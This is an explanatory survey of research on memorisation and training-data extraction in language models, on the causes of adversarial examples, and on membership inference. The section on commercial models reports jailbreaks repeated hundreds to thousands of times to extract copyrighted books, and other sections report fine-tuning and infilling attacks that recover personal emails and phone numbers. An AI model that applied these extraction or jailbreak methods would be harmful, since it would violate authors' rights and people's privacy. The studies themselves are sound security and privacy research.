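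A passage has too many close versions to check them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places. Estimating the total probability of the close versions by sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. The 2026 method instead uses beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial continuations (typically 20) at each step. It then adds up the probabilities of the final continuations that are close enough to the original, which gives a lower bound on the true total. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

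The method identified 2.57% of Wikipedia passages as extractable from OLMo 2 32B, compared with 1.42% for exact matching at the same probability threshold. For some passages, the exact text had a probability of zero while close versions had a combined probability of over 85%. This can happen because the sampler draws only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a passage with even one token outside that set cannot be reproduced exactly.

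### Books in open-weight models

In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues ran the probabilistic test on 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. The researchers tested a new 100-token window about every 10 characters, or roughly 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They overlapped the windows so heavily because they did not know how the training programs had divided the text.

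Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only the first few words of Harry Potter's first chapter, it generated nearly the whole book almost word for word. The search was deterministic, so the result did not depend on lucky sampling. An average over random passages would have hidden how much memorisation varied between books.

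Popularity seems to explain much of the difference in extraction rates between books. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* very closely from its first 500 tokens, and found higher extraction rates for more popular books. They suggest that popular books have more copies in the training data. Experiments with planted canaries can directly measure how repeated copies affect extraction.

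### Books in commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test. They reply to a message instead of continuing it, their developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filters may block what they write. Outsiders usually cannot see the token probabilities either. Ahmed and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025, all of which now have successors. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after many attempts at a known type of jailbreak. After that, the researchers only asked for more, so all of the later text came from the model.

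They compared the output with the book and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table shows their best run with each model for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
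| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which does not show whether the rest of the book is in its weights. Even the 4% extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words.

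Extraction also worked unusually well on Harry Potter. Most runs on the other in-copyright books recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books, two of them still under copyright in the United States. Ahmed and colleagues had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Their results therefore show that safeguards can fail to protect a famous book, but do not establish how often less famous books are at risk.

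Customers can also fine-tune some commercial models, which means training them further on their own examples. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested them on 81 copyrighted books excluded from the fine-tuning data. They report recovering up to 85–90% of a book, with single word-for-word passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on synthetic text led them to reproduce almost none, which suggests that the copying depends on reviving what the models had memorised in their original training and not just on learning the task format.

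### Copying, guessing and matched controls

A model can reproduce training text without having memorised it. In an extreme case from Cooper and colleagues' July 2026 paper on first principles, the prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. The chat version of OLMo 2 32B repeated passages equally often whether they came from its training data or not, in a test of 3,000 of each.

A published method has the same problem, though less obviously. It searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, it succeeds on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method cannot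 show that it did.

Running exactly the same procedure on matched text that the model cannot have seen controls for both copying and guessing. Suppose a researcher has scores for 5,000 such control passages and accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A suspected training passage must then score higher than the fifth-highest control. If it were another unseen passage of the same kind, every rank among the 5,001 scores would be equally likely, so its chance of passing would be at most 5 in 5,001. A prompt that reveals the text raises the control scores too, so no passage passes the test.

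Cooper and colleagues applied this to the Wikipedia passages on which OLMo 2 32B had guessed about a quarter of the apparent 10-token extractions. To keep false positives rare, they could count a 10-token continuation as memorised only if the model gave it a probability above 95%. For a 50-token continuation, a probability of about 1 in 110,000 was enough. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, after subtracting the expected false positives, the 50-token test identified 2.64% of the training passages as memorised, while the 10-token test identified only 1.06%. In the greedy test, by contrast, the raw match rate had been ten times higher for 10-token continuations than for 50-token ones.

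For whole books, the researchers paired each book in Llama's training data with a newer one by the same author, published after the training data ended. The highest score of any passage in the newer book became the threshold. They first had to remove the newer books' quotations of older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which was paired with *The Hunger Games*. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

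By this standard, the model had memorised 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*. Requiring a probability 100,000 times higher than the threshold lowers the first two figures only to 46.4% and 28.4%, so borderline passages account for little of the result. Still, a single newer book is a small sample for estimating how an author's unseen prose might score, and this version of the test has no guaranteed false-positive rate.

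At the highest of these thresholds, 10⁻²¹, it takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage "extractably memorized" only if it beats the control and a realistic number of attempts would produce it. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, and at least 18.7% does if up to five tokens may differ. The distinction could matter in court. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

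### Which earlier claims survive

The main results on books are well supported. The 2025 study counted a passage only if its probability was at least 0.1%, far above anything the unseen books reached, so it probably undercounted memorisation. Ahmed and colleagues required passages of 100 words and supplied only a book's opening. They also tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models got past the first step.

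Studies that rely on short matches provide weaker evidence of memorisation. Liu and colleagues count matches of as few as five words and pool them over 100 attempts for each excerpt. They exclude phrases that overlap with the prompt, which rules out simple copying but not lucky guesses. GPT-4o averaged 7.36% on this measure even before fine-tuning, although its longest match was just 26 words. A model that has learned to write more like a novelist may also produce more five-word matches by chance. A match of 460 consecutive words is too long to be chance, so the finding that fine-tuning can release memorised text still holds, but the figure of 85–90% is much less certain.

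Some researchers argue that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation because models can also complete text they never trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that these researchers did not account for near-copies of the supposedly unseen text in the training data. The reply is convincing for long passages, since the matched controls almost never produced a 50-token match. But several of the people who wrote the reply also wrote the book studies that meet its standard, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

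### Personal details

Harry Potter is close to a worst case for memorisation because copies and quotations of it are all over the web, whereas a private phone number may appear in a single email. Much less is known about how often commercial models leak such private details, partly because outsiders cannot check what the models were trained on. The most useful numbers come from open models fine-tuned on the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

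Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a model with 1.1 billion weights for one pass over these emails. They gave it the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number and calculated its chance of producing that address or number within 10,000 attempts. The chance was at least 50% for 213 of 3,000 email addresses (7.1%) and 5 of 3,000 phone numbers (0.2%).

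The model may have seen an address many times in one pass over the data, because the same address can appear in many messages. Company addresses also tend to follow a pattern, so the model may have inferred some from names in the prompt. Luo and colleagues compared the Enron emails with unseen text, but that text was a collection of spam, which does not share Enron's names or address format. Enron messages held back from training would have been a better control. The phone numbers are harder to guess, so they are probably better evidence of memorisation, but there are only five.

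### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a text full of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the words on both sides of each blank. Luo and colleagues trained one of the same size and on the same data as their ordinary model. The same test recovered only 16 email addresses and no phone numbers from it.

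LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, reproduced 9 email addresses when it filled all the blanks at once and 179 when it filled them one at a time. Luo and colleagues prove that if the model fills the blanks in a fixed order, splitting the work into smaller steps never lowers the chance of an exact copy. The proof assumes that more correct context never makes the model less likely to fill in the remaining blanks correctly.

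Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, argue that this comparison underestimates the risk because it gives the attacker only the text before the missing detail. An attacker might have a redacted document, such as a court release with personal details blacked out, and ask the model to fill in the gaps. They fine-tuned two diffusion language models and an ordinary language model with five passes over 10,000 Enron messages, then measured how many email addresses they could recover exactly.

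| Model | Type | Text before the address | Text on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ordinary | 35.9% | 49.9% |
| LLaDA 8B | diffusion | 16.3% | 40.5% |
| Dream 7B | diffusion | 2.9% | 10.8% |

The ordinary model cannot fill gaps directly, so for the last column the attacker sampled 16 candidates from it and kept the one that best fitted the text that followed. The ordinary model still leaked the most. Diffusion models therefore seem to leak less than ordinary ones of similar size, but by a smaller margin than the left-to-right test suggests. Wang and Asokan warn that a strictly fair comparison is difficult because the models' original training also differed.

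Given the text before and after each phone number, LLaDA filled in 28.9% of the numbers correctly and Dream 35.8%. Before fine-tuning, each got 0.3% or less right. General patterns the models may have learned, such as Enron's usual area codes, are unlikely to explain so many complete numbers. The rates for ordinary prose were far lower. After Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA on general text, also for five passes, it reproduced 0.18% of 100-token excerpts when given the first half, and 0.41% when given the first and last 25 tokens.

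Five passes over a small dataset expose a model to each personal detail more heavily than a large commercial model is exposed to a stray phone number in its training data, and none of these models were trained with differential privacy. The experiments are closer to a company fine-tuning a model on its own correspondence. Further training did not reliably remove the details. After Wang and Asokan trained the fine-tuned LLaDA to follow instructions, they extracted fewer email addresses from it but about as many phone numbers as before.

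## Experiments on why adversarial examples exist

A successful attack shows that a network is vulnerable but not why. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks behave too much like linear classifiers, which explains how many small changes add up to a large one. Their proposal does not explain why networks are so sensitive to these particular changes, or why a change computed for one network so often fools another. Researchers have since proposed two explanations for these observations. The first is that photographs contain patterns that predict the right class but that people cannot see and attackers can easily alter. The second is that networks store more features than they can keep separate, so an attacker can use one feature to disturb another. Researchers have tested both by changing the training data or the network and measuring the effect on robustness.

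### Training on mislabelled attacks

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the object looks (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019). If the two classes are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when it agrees with the label on average, E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change δ, E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] > 0. Non-robust features are useful but fail this second test. Ordinary training produces models that use both kinds, because both help reduce errors.

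To find out whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which hardly anything else could help:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "frog".
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a frog. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the altered image "frog", and treat every other training image in the same way.
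4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

One version used randomly chosen target classes, so what a person sees in an image has nothing to do with its label. The other used a fixed rule, under which every dog, for example, was labelled "frog". The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible features consistently point to a wrong answer. A network that learned from them would classify the dogs in the test set as frogs and score close to zero.

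| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network never saw a correctly labelled image, yet under the fixed rule it scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. The tiny changes must have contained information about what real frogs look like, not just about the first network's quirks. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples arise because networks rely on predictive signals that people do not use. If so, better ordinary training will not remove adversarial examples, since relying on these signals makes a network more accurate.

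### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the attacks also add faint traces of the target class's robust features. These traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a random-target version. They are much less likely to explain the fixed-rule result, where the far stronger visible features all favour the wrong class.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the attacks are unnecessary. A network can learn to classify ordinary images from unaltered images whose labels are all wrong, provided the labels are another network's mistakes. The mistakes contain information about what the first network has learned, and the second network learns it from them. This makes the earlier result with attacked images less surprising, but its conclusion mostly holds, because whatever the second network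 learns must still predict the labels of real photographs.

The most important objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that fools one network without changing the answers of other networks trained the same way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments. Networks trained on ordinary attacks scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule, while those trained on Nakkiran's kind of attack scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that non-robust features need not be the only cause.

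Crawford and colleagues also estimated how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how far each successful attack shifted the copies' combined answer. On their scale, 0 means no shift and 1 is the typical difference between real photographs of the two classes. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1, so these attacks exploited quirks of a single network. At the usual limit of 8/255, only 0.2% scored below 0.1.

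At that radius, then, standard attacks nearly always use features that other networks share. But an attacker who looks for quirks specific to one network can still find them. At 16/255, the attack designed to fool only one network succeeded on 98.1% of images. Removing every non-robust feature from the data would probably not be enough to make a network robust.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used several methods that do not need labels to train networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features. With one of these methods, contrastive learning, the robust features gave 79% of the accuracy achieved with ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the non-robust features only 43%. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to training with labels. However,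 they extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which may partly explain why the features suit that kind of training best.

### Superposition

The second explanation is about how a network stores features. At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the number of dimensions. In a common simplified picture, each feature has its own direction in this space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so features interfere with each other.

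Let aᵢ be the amount of feature i in the input and vᵢ its direction, a vector of length 1. The layer holds the sum h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and a later layer reads feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ_(i≠j) aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The first term is the true amount and the rest is interference. If most features are absent from any one input, most of the aᵢ are zero and the interference stays small. But an attacker can add a little of many features at once, in a combination that never occurs naturally.

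Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) considers the directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (1, −1)/√2. Suppose the network picks the feature with the highest reading, and the attacker adds 0.10 of feature 3.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Highest |
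|---|---|---|---|---|
| True amounts before | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Readings before | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 2 |
| True amounts after | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Readings after | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 1 |

The push on feature 3 raises one reading and lowers the other by 0.07 each, which flips the answer even though the attacker has not changed features 1 and 2. The most efficient attack changes all three features in proportion to vᵢ·(v₁ − v₂), which is 1, −1 and √2 for features 1, 2 and 3. It changes feature 3 the most, although that feature is irrelevant to either answer, and it needs an ℓ2 change of just over 0.05. If each feature had its own dimension, flipping the answer would take a change of 0.071, and the new answer would be correct because feature 1 would then be larger than feature 2.

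### Experiments that vary superposition

Nelson Elhage and others suggested in 2022 that superposition might cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks represent more features when each feature appears in fewer inputs, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by training 30 networks on data in which features appeared at different rates. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. The arrangement of features also matters, since vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged them in opposite pairs.

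This method changes the data along with the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should, if anything, have hidden the effect. Stevinson and colleagues separated superposition from the data more cleanly. Their networks had to compress the evidence in the input into a layer with few dimensions, then pick the class with the most evidence. Because the right answer depends on a simple sum, the researchers could check that an attack had not changed it. The table gives robust accuracy for layers with two and five dimensions.

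| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Layer with five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Having more classes makes the task harder, but that cannot fully explain the decline, because ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave only 11.1%. In a further test with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

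Stevinson and colleagues also compared the attacks PGD found with the most efficient attack predicted from the directions of the features. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0. In a linear network, however, the two attacks should agree closely whatever the cause of the vulnerability, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores and PGD follows gradients. The evidence that superposition is a cause therefore comes mainly from the experiments that vary it.

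### Why attacks transfer

Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between networks because networks trained on similar photographs learn similar non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images made with a single network. Attacks made with that same network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the images.

Stevinson and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to how the networks arrange their features. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the dot products vᵢ·vⱼ are the same, and so is the best attack. They varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which features tended to appear together in the training data. Networks separate features that often occur together, so stronger co-occurrence patterns leave fewer possible arrangements. They tested transfer in 45 pairs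 of networks that differed only in their random initialisation.

| Pattern in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Features appear independently | 5% |
| Features appear in pairs | 33% |
| Each feature tends to appear with its neighbours in a ring | 98% |

The networks in the first row had learned the same task from the same kind of data, but the attacks hardly transferred. Shared features are therefore not always enough for transfer, at least in networks this small. Many features occur together in real photographs, which may be why attacks on image classifiers transfer well.

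### How much superposition explains

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient to create them, and say that other weaknesses may matter more in some networks. The evidence from image classifiers favours this more cautious claim.

Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, interference between the classes predicted well how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1% with the wider layer, but accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. It should have risen much more if interference between the classes were the main weakness.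 The wider network must therefore have had some other weakness, which could include superposition in earlier layers.

A second line of evidence comes from adversarial training, which lowered superposition in Gorton and Lewis's small networks. They also studied ResNet18, a standard image classifier, using a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few features. The reconstructions were more accurate for robust versions of ResNet18, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) instead used autoencoders to estimate the number of features, with mixed results. Adversarial training cut the number by up to 60% on some ten-class tasks but doubled it on some two-class tasks, while making the networks more robust. Both methods are indirect, so neither paper's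 results are conclusive, but the mixed result is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness requires less superposition.

Even where superposition falls, the fall may be a side effect of losing non-robust features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, leaving fewer to pack into the same space. The design made this outcome likely, because the attacks were several times larger than any weak feature. Still, the experiment shows that this loss could explain why robust networks have less superposition.

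### Tests that would separate the explanations

The relabelling experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Gorton and Lewis expect the same result if attacks work through interference, because such attacks would also activate a mixture of useful features from which a new network could learn.

The explanations lead to different predictions about reducing superposition throughout a network without changing its training data or the features it uses. Robustness should improve if interference causes adversarial examples, and should stay about the same if the features themselves are fragile. Gorton and Lewis say no method exists for doing this in a real network. The experiment with the wider output layer comes closest, but it changed only one layer.

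The opposite test removes non-robust features from the data and then trains a network in the ordinary way. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by rebuilding each image from the features that an adversarially trained network uses. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on such images scored 42.2% under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it scored only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. Training on the rebuilt images therefore helps against very small perturbations. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network still used non-robust features, so rebuilding the images had not fully removed them.

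No one has directly tested either explanation in a large modern model. The relabelling experiments used ordinary-sized image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues compared the internal features of a larger image model, a version of CLIP, on 10,000 pairs of original and attacked images, but they did not vary superposition in it. They expect superposition to persist in larger models, which have more dimensions but also more to represent. They call its role in attacks on such models a conjecture.

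## Controlled measurements of memorisation and of its removal

Researchers who train their own models know exactly what is in the training data, which people attacking a finished model usually have to guess. They can remove, add or repeat a record and train again. These experiments measure how much of a model's success on a text comes from having trained on that text, and how much of that effect a remedy removes. They are expensive, so nearly all use models far smaller than commercial ones.

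### Training with and without an example

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman's leave-one-out definition to text under the name counterfactual memorisation. For an example x, it is the average success after training with x minus the average without it:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

S is a random subset of the data, A is the training procedure, and M measures success, for instance as the share of tokens the model predicts correctly.

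Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that removing one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random subset of the data. Each example is in the training data of some models and missing from others, so the same set of models gives a score for every example. In this invented case, six models each try to predict three texts of ten tokens. The numbers show how many tokens each model predicted correctly, in bold where the model trained on that text.

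| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | With | Without | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off news story | **9** | **8** | **10** | 4 | 3 | 5 | 90% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Stock-market template | **10** | 8 | 9 | **10** | **10** | 10 | 100% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Garbled characters | 0 | **1** | 1 | **2** | 2 | **0** | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The template scores low because the models can predict it without training on it, and the garbled text scores low because they fail to learn it even when they do train on it. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 400 models of about 112 million weights, each trained on a random quarter of two million news articles. A notice typed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a formulaic report on share options scored 0.04. The models made 60 passes over the data and began to overfit after about five, so the high scores show how strongly models can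 memorise a text under heavy training but are weak evidence about typical training.

The measure can miss memorised text that is duplicated in the training data. If a text occurs a hundred times, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy scores low even though the text may be easy to extract. Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of duplicates rose.

Feldman and Zhang used their scores to test whether memorising rare examples is useful. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than random ones, even though some were mislabelled and probably did not help.

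They also found 1,641 pairs of training and test images in which the training image was strongly memorised and its presence in training raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs covered 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and in most pairs the two pictures visibly resembled each other. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had such an effect. This is good evidence that some accuracy on unusual photographs depends on memorising individual examples. Feldman had already proved this for a simplified model of data. The effect amounted to a few points of accuracy on ImageNet, and memorisation played a much smaller role on handwritten digits, which vary much less.

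### Canaries, repetition and model size

A canary test plants a made-up secret, such as "the code is" followed by nine random digits, and then checks how the trained model ranks the secret among all the alternatives. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives the usual score, called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

If a model ranks the planted code first among a billion possible codes, the exposure is 29.9. A rank of 1,000 gives an exposure of 19.9, and a code the model never saw typically ranks near the middle, with an exposure of about 1. Because the digits are random, a model cannot rank the planted code, or canary, highly through general knowledge, so a canary gives clearer evidence of memorisation than a real phone number. Nicholas Carlini and others, who introduced the method, planted an invented social security number in the data of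 a small translation model. A single copy had a measurable effect, and with four copies the model memorised the number completely.

Repetition has a disproportionate effect in larger models too. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel reported in 2022 that language models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about a thousand times as often as a passage with one copy, rather than the ten times expected if the effect were proportional.

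Larger models also memorise more of their training data. Carlini and others compared models of different sizes trained on the same text, testing them on a sample weighted towards repeated passages. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages that a model could complete word for word by about 19 percentage points. Savine found a similar effect when fine-tuning Llama 2 on medical reports of drug side effects with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. Larger added matrices led to more memorisation, although the effect levelled off.

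### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much data a model can store. They trained models on random strings, which have no general pattern to learn, so any information the model holds about a string is memorised. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. If a trained model gives a string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a compression program using the model can encode the string in 100 bits, so the model must store the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the whole dataset and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising.

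The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights, for example, stored at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 strings. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, the total for a model with one billion weights is 450 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the random-string experiments had 20 million weights. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts, which would give 250 megabytes for a model of the same size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data approach with another family of models and got 0.78 bits per weight, or about 98 megabytes.

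Even the highest estimate rules out storing most of the training data. An 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as one of Meta's Llama 3 models was, has a capacity of about 0.002 bits per training token. But a model with such a low average could still memorise particular records. Ten random digits take about 33 bits, so 1% of a one-billion-weight model's capacity could hold about a million ten-digit phone numbers.

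Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text with every duplicate removed. When the dataset was small, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the dataset grew, the share of passages they could complete fell until it nearly equalled the share for passages they had never seen. At that point, successful guessing explained all the apparent extraction.

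### Membership inference with thousands of models

Membership inference can detect memorisation too weak for extraction to reveal. The likelihood ratio attack, one of the strongest methods, trains many reference models, some with a given record and some without it. It then checks whether the target model's loss on that record is closer to those of the first group or the second. Until 2025 nobody had run the attack on large language models, because it requires training a hundred or more models of the same kind as the target.

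Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models on web text and used 128 reference models for each attack. The table gives their results for models that made one pass over about 20 tokens per weight, a standard recipe. AUC is the chance that the attack gives a random member of the training set a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

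| Weights | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every model size but never reached 0.7. There was no clear trend with size because the larger models were also trained on more data. When Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset fixed, larger models were consistently more vulnerable.

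Repeated passes through the data raised the AUC substantially. A 44-million-weight model had an AUC of 0.620 when trained for one pass through its full dataset, and 0.744 when trained instead for two passes through half of it, the same total amount of training. Ten passes raised the AUC of a 140-million-weight model from 0.573 to 0.797.

Texts that the membership inference attack identified correctly were still hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be members, 713 were members, but extracting even the easiest of these once, with 90% probability, would take about 230,000 attempts. The final version of the study, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, adds that many decisions about individual texts are no more stable than a coin flip, because they change with the random choices made in training.

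### Why a failed membership attack does not prove privacy

Most membership attacks on language models don't use the reference models, and many do little better than guessing. The simplest attack flags any text with a low loss. Suppose a common sentence has a loss of 2 whether or not the model trained on it, and a rare record has a loss of 6 without training and 5 with it. An attack that flags every loss below 3 always flags the sentence and never the record. Only a comparison with reference models would show that 5 is low for that record.

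Averages can also hide people who are badly exposed. If an attack identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about the rest, its AUC is 0.5005. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for the success of the low-loss attack, and it predicted the results fairly well for models of up to 1.5 billion weights. The formula implies that the attack is useless against models trained on more than about 100 tokens per weight, as most now are. But it covers only the average text and one weak attack, so unusual records may still be exposed and better attacks may still work.

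Weak membership signals from single paragraphs can also become strong when combined. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) combined them to infer whether whole documents and datasets were in the training data. If an attack is right about each paragraph 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 paragraphs is right about 98% of the time. Someone with a hundred blog posts in the training data is therefore more exposed than a test on single paragraphs would suggest.

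High success rates can also be misleading. Several attacks reportedly reached an AUC of about 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues point out that the tests compared older training texts with newer unseen ones. An attack can score well on such a test by recognising when a text was written.

### Deduplication

Because repetition causes much memorisation, the obvious remedy is to remove repeated text before training. A program searches the data for long identical strings, or compares fingerprints of documents to find near-copies, and keeps one version. Katherine Lee and others found in 2021 that one 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times in a widely used web dataset. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often.

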